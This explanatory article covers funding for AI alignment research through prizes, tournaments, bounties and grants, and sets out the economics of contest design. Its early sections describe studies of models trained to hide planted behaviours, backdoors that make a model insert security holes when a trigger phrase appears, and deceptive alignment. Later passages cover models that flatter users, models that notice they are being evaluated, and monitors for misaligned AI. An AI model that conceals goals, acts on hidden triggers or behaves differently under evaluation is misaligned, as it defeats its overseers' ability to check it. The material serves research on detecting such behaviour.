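# Prizes and tournaments for AI alignment research

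## What prizes, tournaments, bounties and grants pay for

Research funders can pay before the work starts, based on a plan, or wait and pay for a result. Researchers working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, can seek both kinds of funding. Governments and foundations give them grants. Companies, charities and fund managers run contests with prizes for work such as finding a behaviour that the organiser has hidden in a model or writing a good paper on a set question.

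### Alignment, interpretability and auditing

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. For example, a chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of can end up agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds, which is not what the company that trained it wanted. Researchers call this sycophancy, and alignment research includes measuring it and finding ways to train it out.

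Interpretability means explaining a model's behaviour from its internal computations. A language model is a neural network, in which text is converted to lists of numbers and passed through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights, which were set during training, and passes the results to the next layer. These results are called activations. Unlike the weights, activations depend on the input, so they record what the network computed at each step for that input. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, read its activations and alter them partway through.

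In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tried to bring out behaviour that a model had learned to conceal by pushing it towards honesty. They recorded activations at the model's fortieth layer on pairs of honest and dishonest responses and took the difference between the two. They then added this difference, called a steering direction, to the activations while the model answered questions.

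Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment was in auditing, which means examining a model for hidden or undesirable behaviour. (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use "audit" more broadly, for any formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard.) They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then questioned each model and finished with ten guesses at the behaviour. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, they had a ground truth, meaning an answer that the organiser knows and can check an entry against. The agent guessed right in 35.5% of its runs with ordinary conversation alone, but in only 22.3% with the honesty direction. The best tool, in which a second model wrote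 many varied passages of text for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how Marks and colleagues had one team train a model towards a hidden objective while other teams, who did not know the objective, tried to find it. Several succeeded, but the one team without access to the model's training data failed.

### Backdoors and triggers

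Some contests use models with a planted backdoor, also called a trojan. This is behaviour that a developer or attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model might write sound code unless the prompt contains a certain phrase, in which case it inserts a security hole. Ordinary testing is a poor defence because the tester would have to happen to use that phrase.

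Alignment researchers study backdoors partly because they worry about deceptive alignment, as *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) explains. Deceptive alignment is the possibility that an advanced AI system learns to cooperate when subtle cues indicate that it is in training, and stops cooperating when those cues are missing. The presence or absence of the cues would then act much like a backdoor trigger. However, an attacker plants a backdoor, whereas deceptive alignment would arise from training itself, so a method that catches planted backdoors may miss deceptive alignment. The methods most likely to transfer are those that find the internal mechanism, which is active when the trigger is present and inactive on most random inputs. This is one reason backdoor detection contests may give entrants the model's weights, and with them the activations, instead of a chat window.

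### Before or after the work, by standard or by rank

Prizes, tournaments, bounties and grants differ in whether the money comes before or after the work, and in whether it depends on meeting an absolute standard or on rank among competitors.

A grant is money that a funder pays before the work is done, based on a proposal or a track record. One example is *The Alignment Project*, a fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* put its total at more than £27 million in February 2026, with individual projects typically receiving between £50,000 and £1 million. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*, a call from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in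 models. Grant applicants also compete with one another, but they are judged on the promise of their work, and payment does not depend on the outcome. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) describes grants as subsidies for research input and prizes as rewards for research output.

A prize is money that a funder pays after the work is done, for a result that meets announced conditions or that judges consider the best. Brennan and Macauley, of the think tank Resources for the Future, give two examples with conditions that an outsider could check. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million for a craft that could fly a person 100 kilometres high twice within two weeks. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 for making its film recommendations 10 per cent more accurate. Neither sponsor had to decide in advance who would succeed or how.

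A tournament pays entrants, who can be people, teams or AI agents, according to their rank rather than the absolute quality of their work. In a pure tournament, the best entry wins even if the field is weak, and an excellent entry that comes fourth earns nothing if there are only three prizes. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, for research on how AI systems treat one another, roughly follows this format, with a first prize of $20,000, two further prizes and a deadline of 1 May 2027. A few contests pay in cryptocurrency tokens, including the competition to build steering tools described in TAO Daily's *Apex x Aurelius*.

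A bounty is a fixed payment for each qualifying result. AI developers run bug bounty programmes, for example. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, describes these as a way to get users to find and report vulnerabilities so that the developer can fix them. If ten people report ten different faults, each is paid in full, even if someone else found a more impressive one.

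Organisers do not always distinguish between rewarding entrants for meeting a standard and rewarding them for ranking highest. Challenge Works' *10 Must-Reads on Prizes* (2026) describes challenge prizes as a reward for whoever can "first or most effectively" solve a problem. "First" implies a fixed objective, with the money going to whoever meets it soonest, if anyone does, while "most effectively" implies a closing date and a comparison of entries. According to a comment on Rethink Priorities' literature review *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation*, an organiser who sets a fixed deadline can leave the goal fairly vague, but may have to choose among entries that are all unsatisfactory. A prize with a fixed objective can stay open for a long time, as the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics have, but the objective has to be very clear.

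### Mixed cases

Suppose a funder offers $1 million for an auditing tool that meets a demanding standard, and guarantees $100,000 to the best entry even if nothing meets it. This combines a $1 million prize with an absolute standard and a $100,000 tournament. If entrants think the standard is out of reach, they are competing only in the tournament, and the funder may spend $100,000 on something useless. A guaranteed prize pool is a different sort of promise, which commits the organiser to spending a certain amount but leaves open how good an entry must be to get a share.

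A best-paper award is a tournament by the two questions, since the money comes after the work and the judges compare papers, but the winners may not have been competing for it. Harms (2026), in *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, announced $48,000 in awards on top of $27,000 he had given out in July. The money went to about two dozen researchers for work on alignment, particularly on corrigibility, the readiness of an AI system to accept correction from people. Harms chose the winners on his own judgement and passed over some of the most important thinkers in the field because they were already well known. The winners could hardly have aimed at these prizes, since no conditions had been announced while they worked. Rethink Priorities calls this kind of award a recognition prize, as distinct from an inducement prize, which has criteria fixed in advance.

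A recognition prize can work as a tournament if researchers expect it, as they do an annual best-paper award. Harms hopes to make his awards regular, predictable and large so that researchers will aim for them. Some recognition prizes are closer to grants. The National Research Council's *Concerning Federally Sponsored Inducement Prizes in Engineering and Science* (1999) discusses "genius" awards, which let winners spend less time on grant applications and more on research. Funders give these awards in recognition of past work, but the money supports future work.

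Some prizes begin with a grant. The Longitude Prize on ALS rewards the use of AI to find drug targets for a progressive nerve disease. UK Fundraising's *Longitude Prize on ALS awards £2 million to 20 teams* (2026) gives the schedule: £100,000 to each of 20 teams at the start, £200,000 to each of ten in 2027, £500,000 to each of five in 2028, and £1 million to the winner in early 2031. On those figures, the organisers will have paid out £6.5 million before they award the final £1 million. The first payment is effectively a grant. The middle payments are both prizes and grants, because they reward the teams that did best in the previous stage and fund their work in the next. Only the last £1 million, for the target with the strongest therapeutic potential, is purely a tournament prize.

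In alignment research, Schmidt Sciences has announced an interpretability programme that combines grant-style support with a contest. Researchers in universities and non-profit organisations will receive support and compete against each other in a contest about deceptive behaviour in language models. The blue teams, which are responsible for detection, will not know in advance what there is to find.

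### No agreed test for alignment

An altimeter could largely settle whether a team had won the X Prize. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for alignment, and Singapore AISI observes that the literature contains many definitions of the term, not all compatible. Bengio and colleagues define it as the propensity of a model or system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. Scientists also still largely lack an understanding of what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, researchers have therefore settled for the behavioural part of the definition, ensuring that AI behaves as intended.

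Even that part is hard to test. According to Singapore AISI, mathematical methods for bounding the probability of bad behaviour cannot yet give strong assurances about the most capable systems. Evaluators therefore rely on trying models out in staged situations, which models can now often distinguish from real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) looked for signs that models would sabotage safety research. It describes its results as "some evidence" against this tendency, but warns that they are harder to interpret because the models can recognise evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

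A model's good score may also fail to carry over to the products companies build on it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a trial with three leading models. The same instructions, meant to make a model help users verify its answers, raised one model's score to the maximum and had no measurable effect on another's. Examining a model's internals does not yet solve this problem. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for interpretability methods as one of the field's main difficulties, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider set of networks whose true explanation researchers already know, so that they can check their methods.

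Prize conditions are hard to write for something nobody can test. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, is pessimistic about specifying a solution to alignment, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough technical detail. He considers a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars, paid only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agrees that someone has solved the problem. But he doubts that one large prize at the end is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

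In practice, every alignment contest pays for something narrower than alignment. Often the organiser scores a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the research value it wants. The proxy can be far from that value, as in a contest from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, promise a total of at least $100,000 in later rounds for better algorithms for estimating the average output of a small neural network *M* from its weights θ. The network initially has eight hidden layers, each 256 numbers wide, and the quantity to estimate is E[*M*<sub>θ</sub>(*X*)], where the input *X* is a list of 256 independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution. The problem is mathematically well defined, and an organiser can check an answer by running the network on a very large number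 of random inputs. But the weights are also random, so the network has learned nothing and has no hidden behaviour to find. A winning entry therefore contributes to alignment only if the technique, or the understanding behind it, carries over to trained networks.

*AuditBench* reports a measured example of a misleading proxy. Some auditing tools did well when Sheshadri and colleagues assessed their output separately, but did not help the agent that had to use them. The agent sometimes neglected the tool or could not separate useful evidence from noise. A contest that scored tools by their separate output would have paid for some that do not help an auditor. The company with the flattering chatbot made the same kind of mistake when it rewarded approval instead of good answers.

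Organisers have three ways of deciding whom to pay. Judges can read the entries and choose those they think best. The organiser can plant an answer, such as a backdoor with its trigger, and pay whoever finds it. Or a program can score each entry using a metric, preferably on held-out data, which the organiser keeps from the entrants and uses only for scoring.

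## When paying after success works better than a grant

The case for paying after success rests on five premises. The funder cannot tell in advance who will succeed. Researchers know more about their own chances than the funder does. Checking a solution takes less work than finding one. The publicity around a prize draws effort that the money alone would not. The funder pays only for results. Delaney relies on most of these when he argues for prizes in AI safety, but he adds that if the likely winner is obvious, the funder should give that person the money in advance.

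### Patents, prizes and research contracts

*The Economics of Invention Incentives* (Wright, 1983) compares three ways of paying for an invention: patents, prizes and research contracts, which pay for the work itself, much as grants do. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit Wright with the first formal treatment of how the choice should depend on who knows what. If a public funder knew the cost and value of every project, it could pick those with the largest net benefit and pay for them on delivery. Choosing how to pay becomes difficult when researchers know things the funder does not.

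A patent lets inventors decide what to try, and they lose money if nobody wants the invention. But a patent holder can charge a monopoly price, so some people who would benefit go without. Patents would therefore be a poor way to pay for a method of auditing AI models, which does the most good if every developer uses it. A prize also lets researchers decide what to try, and the result can be free to all. But the funder has to choose the amount, so it needs a rough idea of what a solution is worth, whereas to write a good research contract it needs to know what the work should cost and who can do it.

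Sponsors can badly misjudge an invention's value. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) describes how the inventor John Hyatt set out to win a nineteenth-century prize for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. He invented celluloid, realised it had many other uses, and patented it instead of claiming the prize.

Maurer and Scotchmer also criticise models such as Wright's for assuming that everyone knows what research is possible, when a good idea may occur to only one person. A funder that chooses among researchers it has heard of may miss that person, whereas an open prize gives them a reason to come forward.

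### Ten teams that may or may not know their ability

Suppose only one of ten teams can solve a problem, at a cost of $60,000. Each team knows whether it can, but the funder doesn't know which team is capable. If the funder offers a $100,000 prize, the capable team enters, solves the problem and makes $40,000, while the other nine don't enter. If the funder instead gives a $60,000 grant to a team picked at random, it has a one in ten chance of getting a solution. Giving grants to all ten teams would guarantee a solution but cost $600,000.

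Now suppose that no team knows its ability, and each has a 10% chance of success. The $100,000 prize is worth at most $10,000 to each team, so no team spends $60,000 and the funder gets nothing. Ten grants still cost $600,000, and they give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65) if the teams' outcomes are independent. If all ten teams rely on the same doubtful assumption, the chance could be as low as 10%.

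The funder could offer a larger prize. For all ten teams to break even on average, the prize would have to be about $921,000, split if several succeed. Since there is a 65% chance that the funder has to pay, the average cost is $600,000, the same as ten grants. The larger prize shifts the risk from the funder to the teams but saves no money, because it has to cover the failed attempts too. Maurer and Scotchmer make the same point about medicines. The pharmaceutical industry's trade body estimates that fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeeds, and companies cannot identify the failures in advance. The reward for a successful drug must therefore be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

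Real teams usually have some idea of their chances. Leaving rivals aside, a team that cares only about average returns will enter if it thinks its chance of winning exceeds the cost divided by the prize, which is 60% in this example. The prize therefore attracts confident teams, who may not be the most able. However, an overconfident team that enters wastes its own money rather than the funder's, which it would waste if it had a grant.

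IPdigIT's *To induce innovation should we praise the prizes* (2014) quotes the economists Clancy and Moschini, who observe that research depends on specialised skills that are unevenly spread and usually impossible to observe from outside. This is good evidence that funders know little about researchers' abilities, but it does not show that researchers can judge their own chances of success. A team that has found triggers in several small models probably has a fair idea of whether it can find another. Nobody has fully explained how a large model works, so ten teams attempting it may know as little about their chances as the funder does. A prize therefore suits finding triggers better than explaining a large model.

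### Track records and hidden effort

Grants can also reward results if researchers apply for them repeatedly. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that the US National Institutes of Health pays researchers in advance and does not withhold the money if a project fails. If each researcher could get only one grant, some might take the money and do little. But researchers who want another grant need results from the last one, so a series of grants works much like a series of prizes. A track record also helps the funder predict who will succeed.

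Grants work less well for newcomers, who have no track record. Government agencies can find it costly to assess rival applicants and monitor the winners, according to the National Research Council's *Inducement Prizes and Existing Public Policy Instruments* (1999). Federal grant applicants must also follow accounting and reporting rules. A prize spares entrants this burden and may attract a wider range of people, especially if they consider the criteria clear and fair.

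Rietzke and Yu Chen argue that a grant may be cheaper than a prize even when researchers know their own ability and the funder does not. In their model, the probability of success is θ*y*ρ(*x*), where θ is the researcher's ability, *y* is effort and *x* is spending on things such as equipment. The function ρ rises with spending, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The funder can always verify the spending. If it can also observe effort, so that only ability is hidden, the best scheme is a pure grant for researchers of every ability.

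A prize is worth more to people who are more likely to win it. Suppose a funder wants to attract a team that has a 50% chance of success and would spend $60,000 on the work. The prize has to be at least $120,000 for that team to expect to break even. A team that is certain to succeed would collect the same $120,000 for $60,000 of work. A $60,000 grant, however, would be worth the same to both teams.

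Applicants who expect to fail would also like a grant, but the funder can discourage them by paying slightly less than the full cost. Suppose success is worth $10,000 to a team in its own right, perhaps because it helps the members' careers. A team certain to succeed will accept a $55,000 grant for $60,000 of work, but a team certain to fail will not. In an earlier version of the model, Rietzke uses this reasoning to explain matching grants, which require recipients to put in some of their own money.

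The case for prizes is stronger when the funder cannot observe effort. If the funder knows the researcher's ability but not their effort, Rietzke and Chen find that it should offer a prize equal to the full value it places on success, and charge an entry fee. If it can observe neither ability nor effort, it should always offer the most able researchers a prize for success, but may offer less able ones only a grant. The grant still encourages some effort because better equipment makes each hour of work more productive. A funder of alignment research can check a bill for computing time, but it can hardly tell whether someone spent the afternoon thinking hard about a strange result. Prizes are therefore more useful for projects that depend on that kind of thinking.

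### Checking the solution and trusting the sponsor

Someone also has to check whether an entry deserves the prize. Delaney contrasts mathematical proofs, which are far easier to check than to find, with policy ideas, which may be as hard to assess as to think of. Gallini and Scotchmer add that a patent office can leave value to the courts, which consider only disputed patents, whereas a prize sponsor that wants to pay according to value has to appraise every invention. With a prize for a new vaccine, they write, the sponsor might pay for a mediocre vaccine before a better one arrives, or invent reasons not to pay for a good one.

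Funders can choose problems whose solutions cost little to test. Delaney's suggestions include a prize in AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that flags malicious actions by a stronger one. To win, the supervisor would have to reach a minimum reliability within a computing limit. An entrant might still meet these conditions without solving the underlying problem.

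Entrants also have to trust the sponsor. *Prizes vs Patents*, a summary of the economic literature, reports Wright's concern that an authority might offer inventors too little once their inventions exist. Maurer and Scotchmer argue that a court or other enforcer must be able to observe something about the merits of the invention, and that sponsors who award prizes repeatedly are easier to believe. A legally binding contract can help. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to subsidise purchases of a pneumococcal vaccine suited to poor countries. According to *Prizes vs Patents*, economists who reviewed the scheme associate it with more than 150 million immunisations but do not know what would have happened without it.

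Contracts are of limited use if the sponsor runs out of money. Delaney recommends a funding body with a very low risk of bankruptcy. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund financed by the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, listed alignment prizes among the projects it wanted to see, but the exchange went bankrupt that November.

### Publicity

Delaney thinks a prize with a strong reputation can draw much more effort than the cash would justify. He cites the driverless vehicle races run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which brought a variety of talented people into the field. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) also lists publicity as an advantage of prizes.

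But Rethink Priorities, in a brief 2022 study of a possible alignment prize, notes that the size of a prize correlates only weakly with its prestige. The Millennium Prize Problems carry prestige because mathematicians already respected the problems and the people who chose them. An alignment prize might therefore gain more from well-known judges than from an extra million dollars. Rethink Priorities also warns that publicity from a poorly defined contest could make alignment research look frivolous, or get talented people interested in making AI more powerful instead of safer.

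A prize may help with a different reputational problem. Some researchers would rather not accept grants from employees of AI companies, especially senior ones. Delaney suggests that these donors could endow a prize with clear criteria and independent judges, which he thinks would reduce the concern but not remove it.

### Does paying later save money?

According to Delaney, donors who expect very high investment returns have another reason to prefer prizes, since they can keep the money invested until someone wins. He thinks the money could easily more than double in that time. If an investment doubles in two years, for example, a donor can set aside $60,000 today to fund a $120,000 prize.

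A comment on Delaney's essay points out that this works only if the donor expects a higher return than the entrant does. If everyone can double their money in a year, £1 million today is worth the same to an entrant as £2 million next year, so a donor who pays a year later has to offer twice as much.

The capable team in the earlier example has to spend $60,000 now. Suppose it must wait two years for the prize, during which the donor's money doubles. If the team could have doubled its own money too, it needs a prize of at least $120,000, so the donor has to set aside $60,000 today, the same as a grant would cost. If the team's savings would have earned nothing, a $60,000 prize covers its costs, and the donor has to set aside only $30,000. But if the team has to borrow at a rate that triples its debt in that time, it needs $180,000, and the donor has to set aside $90,000. Deferred payment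 is therefore cheaper than a grant when entrants have idle savings or an employer who covers their costs, and more expensive when they have to borrow.

Delaney's second reason to wait is that more advanced AI systems may be able to help judge the entries, whereas assessing grant applications now takes up scarce experts' time. But entrants would have to do the work without knowing how good those judges will be.

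### Entrants without savings or compute

Some researchers cannot borrow at a reasonable rate. They may be good enough to win but unable to live without a salary for a year or pay for the computing time for experiments on large models. A prize large enough to cover these costs does not help them if it arrives too late.

Others could afford to enter but dislike the risk. A team that spends $60,000 for a 65% chance of winning $100,000 will gain $5,000 on average, but it has a 35% chance of losing the $60,000, and many sensible people would turn that down. A foundation that supports a hundred projects can accept such odds much more easily because its losses and gains will tend to even out. Delaney notes that researchers may avoid risks that would be worth taking for society. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the riskier the research, the more of the risk the funder should take on, either by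 covering costs in advance or by committing to pay.

Established computer scientists have less reason to compete for prizes because they often earn a good deal already. A colleague quoted in the Rethink Priorities study suspects that the people most attracted by prize money may not be the best researchers. Delaney suggests restricting some alignment prizes to people outside the leading AI companies, who are more likely to care about the cash. The Rethink Priorities study also considers offering alignment researchers very large salaries, which would buy nearly full-time work, while a prize may buy only ten hours of someone's spare time.

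### Combining a grant with a prize

A funder can give a grant for the costs it can check and offer a prize to cover the rest. Suppose that, for each of the ten teams that do not know their ability, $50,000 of the costs is computing time and $10,000 is the researchers' own labour. The funder gives each team a $50,000 grant for computing and promises $100,000 to every team that succeeds. With a 10% chance of success, the promise is worth $10,000 to each team, just enough to cover its labour. On average the funder pays $500,000 in grants and $100,000 in prizes, the same $600,000 as before. But the teams no longer have to find the money for computing, and they now have a reason to work hard.

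Gallini and Scotchmer write that a funder who knows the value of an invention, but not which firms are efficient, should offer a menu of contracts that combine fixed payments with prizes. The contract a firm chooses reveals something about its efficiency. For example, a researcher who is confident of success might accept a smaller fixed payment in return for a larger prize. The best contract for each firm also depends on how efficient the others are, which makes the menu hard to design.

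A simpler option is to give many small grants and then larger ones to the most promising recipients. Maurer and Scotchmer describe a NASA institute that gave up to $75,000 to explore ideas for space propulsion, and up to $500,000 to test those that passed the first stage. NASA took up one of the ideas, magnetic sails pushed by the solar wind, for further development. Critics said another idea contradicted known physics. A small first grant limits the cost of such mistakes, but someone still has to notice them before awarding a larger one.

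A funder can also reward success with an advantage in winning follow-on work. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) studies cases where a funder needs someone to come up with an idea and then someone to implement it cheaply. In its model, the best scheme mainly relies on favouring the innovator for the second job if the idea is valuable enough, with a cash prize as a supplement. An AI company that wanted a new auditing method could promise the inventor an advantage in bidding to build the finished tool. This would suit a team that wants to build tools, but not an academic who wants to move on to the next problem.

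### A very large prize for solving alignment

A grand prize for solving alignment, such as the one Delaney considers, is appealing because even a very small chance of winning it would be worth a lot. A risk-neutral team would spend $60,000 trying to win a $1 billion prize if it thought its chance of winning was 6 in 100,000. However, nobody can reliably distinguish a chance that small from no chance at all.

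The Rethink Priorities study starts from a guess that people had spent 7 million hours on the Millennium Prize Problems over about 20 years. It estimates that a reasonably well-run alignment prize might attract one-fortieth as much work, or about 175,000 hours, compared with the 3.1 million hours people had already spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 per hour of work, and a $100 million prize that attracted the same amount of work would cost about $570 per hour.

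These figures are very rough. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and got the 7 million by multiplying someone else's guess for one problem by seven. He also came to doubt that the Millennium prizes were a good comparison. Cost per hour is also an odd way to judge a prize that the funder pays only if someone succeeds. A billion dollars would be cheap for a real solution to alignment, even if it took the winner a weekend. If nobody wins, the funder keeps the money, but the entrants lose their time and the field may lose some of its reputation.

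The greater difficulty is deciding when someone has won. Maurer and Scotchmer think a prize with a standard announced in advance makes sense when the sponsor knows what it needs. Sponsors know they need aligned AI, but there is still no agreed test of whether a system is aligned. A solution would also have to work on systems more capable than any the judges could test.

Delaney's panel of safety researchers would avoid the need for a technical standard. But outsiders may not want to spend years on a problem if winning depends on the opinion of a few experts, a concern raised in the Rethink Priorities study. The two dangers that Gallini and Scotchmer describe for vaccines would also apply. If the panel paid too early, companies might treat the award as proof that their systems were safe. Delaney therefore wants a very high bar. But a higher bar makes the panel less likely ever to pay, which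 makes the prize worth less to potential entrants.

Another comment on Delaney's essay proposes splitting the $1 billion into a hundred awards of $10 million. For each of ten years, ten successive annual juries would decide who had done most to make things go well in that year. Nobody would have to define a solution, and later juries could correct the mistakes of earlier ones. But researchers would have to guess what future juries will value, and each award would be $10 million whether the best contribution was a breakthrough or a modest improvement.

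Delaney sees more promise in prizes for technology to verify how people are using AI chips, because a funder can specify in detail what it needs. One proposal is to modify data centres so they can run existing AI models but not train new ones. A funder could pay for a working prototype that meets set standards of cost and quality, or promise in advance to buy a certain number of the devices.

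## How prize structure and the number of entrants change effort

The more rivals a team faces for a prize, the smaller its chance of winning, and the less reason it may have to work hard. But a sponsor may still want many entrants, because any extra one might have the best idea.

### The Tullock model

In the standard model of a contest, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, entrants can't recover what they spend, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If one team spends $30,000 and its only rival spends $10,000, the first team has a 75% chance of winning.

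Suppose *n* equally able entrants compete for a prize worth *V*. If one of them spends *x* and the others spend *Y* between them, its expected profit is

*Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

Another dollar of effort raises its expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)². This gain shrinks as *x* grows, so the entrant should keep spending until the gain has fallen to exactly one dollar, which happens when *VY* = (*x* + *Y*)². Equally able entrants all face the same choice and spend the same amount, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and the total is *nx*. The condition becomes *V*(*n* − 1)*x* = *n*²*x*², which gives

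*x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*²

for each entrant and (*n* − 1)*V*/*n* for all of them together. Each entrant wins with probability 1/*n*, so its expected profit is *V*/*n* − (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*², or *V*/*n*². With a prize of $100,000, the figures are:

| Entrants | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 5 | $16,000 | $80,000 | $4,000 |
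| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $10 |

Adding entrants reduces what each one spends but increases the total, which gets closer and closer to the value of the prize.

Effort also falls when the entrants are badly matched. If one of two teams needs two dollars to achieve what the other achieves with one, each spends about $22,200 instead of $25,000. The weaker team has only a one in three chance of winning, so it has less reason to try, and the stronger team can stay ahead while spending less.

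The model assumes that entrants care only about average returns, know how many rivals they have, and choose their effort without seeing what the others do. It also treats effort as interchangeable, which is often wrong for research. If ten teams each spend $9,000 on the same experiment, they spend $90,000 on something the sponsor needed only once. If one team has an idea that makes the experiment unnecessary, its $9,000 may be worth more than the $81,000 the other teams spend.

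### Limiting entry

A sponsor who needs one good auditing tool cares about the best entry, not the total effort. Economists call a contest for the best innovation a research tournament. In *Digging for Golden Carrots*, Taylor (1995) presents it as a solution when an ordinary contract may be unenforceable because the sponsor cannot observe the researchers' work and a court cannot verify the value of what they produce. The sponsor instead promises a fixed prize for the most valuable innovation. Taylor concludes that the sponsor should limit entry, because each researcher puts in less effort as the number of contestants grows.

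*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) notes that in some models, including Fullerton and McAfee's (1999), the ideal number of entrants is two. The Tullock model, by contrast, predicts more total effort from a larger field. Entry fees partly explain the difference.

Suppose a sponsor wants $50,000 of total effort from equally able teams. It needs a $100,000 prize with two teams, but only about $55,600 with ten. If the sponsor charges the highest entry fees that teams will accept, its net cost is about $50,000 in both cases. Each of the two teams expects a profit of $25,000, so the sponsor can charge each almost that much and recover nearly $50,000. Each of the ten teams expects a profit of only about $560, so the sponsor can recover at most about $5,600.

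Once the sponsor charges for places, a larger field saves no money. It may cost more, because each entrant has to set up its own project and the sponsor has to evaluate each entry. The smallest field that still creates competition is two teams.

The argument for limiting a tournament to two entrants depends on picking the right two. Fullerton and McAfee study auctions for places in a tournament, which let a sponsor choose teams by what they will pay. But researchers without savings may be unable to bid, and a sponsor who relied on track records instead could miss capable newcomers.

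### Overspending in the laboratory

People in laboratory contests tend to spend more than theory predicts. In *Contests with Entry Fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2023), players chose whether to pay a fee to enter a contest and, if they entered, how much to bid. They overbid at every fee and group size tested. Too few people entered when the fee was low, and too many when it was high. A sponsor who sets a high fee to limit the field may therefore get more entrants than planned.

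Overspending hurts entrants most in a crowded contest. In the ten-team example, each team expects a profit of $1,000, so if every team spends $10,000 instead of $9,000, their expected profit is zero. With only two teams, each would have to double its spending, from $25,000 to $50,000, before its expected profit fell to zero. The sponsor gets extra work at first, but teams that lose money may not enter the next contest.

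A team can reasonably spend more than the cash prize alone justifies, because winning may also improve its reputation. If that reputation is worth $50,000 to a team, on top of a $100,000 prize, the team is competing for $150,000. In a field of ten such teams, each should spend $13,500. Some alignment researchers will also care about solving the problem, although they can get that satisfaction without winning.

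### Letting everyone in

Sponsors often ignore the advice to keep contests small. Boudreau and colleagues mention a competition, open to anyone, that Florence held in 1418 to design its cathedral dome, an architectural problem that had gone unsolved for 50 years. The winner was Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker. In 2000, the mining company Goldcorp offered $500,000 for help finding gold at a disappointing site in Ontario. More than 1,400 people took part, and the contest led to 44 productive new targets.

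In both cases, the sponsor had little idea who would find the answer or how. Terwiesch and Xu added this kind of uncertainty to the theory of contests in 2008. If entrants try different approaches, each one gives the sponsor another chance at an exceptional result. But each entrant still makes less effort when there are more of them, so whether the sponsor should open the contest depends on which effect is larger.

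When teams can't be sure which approach will work, a larger field can produce a better winning entry even though each team puts in less effort. Suppose a team's score is the sum of points for effort and points for luck, where luck is how well its approach turns out to suit the problem. Effort points are proportional to spending in the Tullock example, so each team earns 25 in a field of two and 9 in a field of ten. Luck adds anything from 0 to 100 points, with every value equally likely. The luckiest of two teams gets 67 points on average, and the luckiest of ten gets 91. The winning score therefore averages about 92 with two teams and 100 with ten.

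Now suppose everyone knows roughly what to do, and luck adds at most 10 points to a team's score. The luckiest of two teams gets 7 points from luck on average, and the luckiest of ten gets 9. The eight extra teams add only about 2 points of luck, but they discourage the others, so the winning score falls from about 32 with two teams to about 18 with ten.

The benefit of having many entrants depends on their chances of success being independent. If ten teams all use the same software in the same way, they will succeed or fail together, and the sponsor has one chance rather than ten. Boudreau and colleagues also cite a finding that solvers at InnoCentive, a company that runs scientific contests for clients, were more likely to succeed when the problem was further from their own field. A sponsor may therefore gain more from an entrant with an unusual background than from another specialist.

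### Rivalry on TopCoder

Boudreau and colleagues tested these ideas on data from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests. They studied the contests it held between 2001 and 2007 for its more highly rated members, who had 75 minutes to solve three problems. Software tested each solution, and competitors earned more points for a correct one the sooner they submitted it. TopCoder divided the entrants, typically several hundred, into groups of up to 20 called rooms, and competitors could see who else was in their room. Any cash prizes depended on rank within the room.

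Many rooms worked on the same problem, so the researchers could compare results on that problem with different numbers of direct rivals. They had 9,661 observations across 645 problems. Nearly all the rooms held between 15 and 20 people. The numbers varied partly because some people signed up but decided not to appear, without knowing the problems or their rivals. The researchers also adjusted for the skill ratings of the people in each room. The comparison is therefore close to an experiment, although nobody deliberately varied room size.

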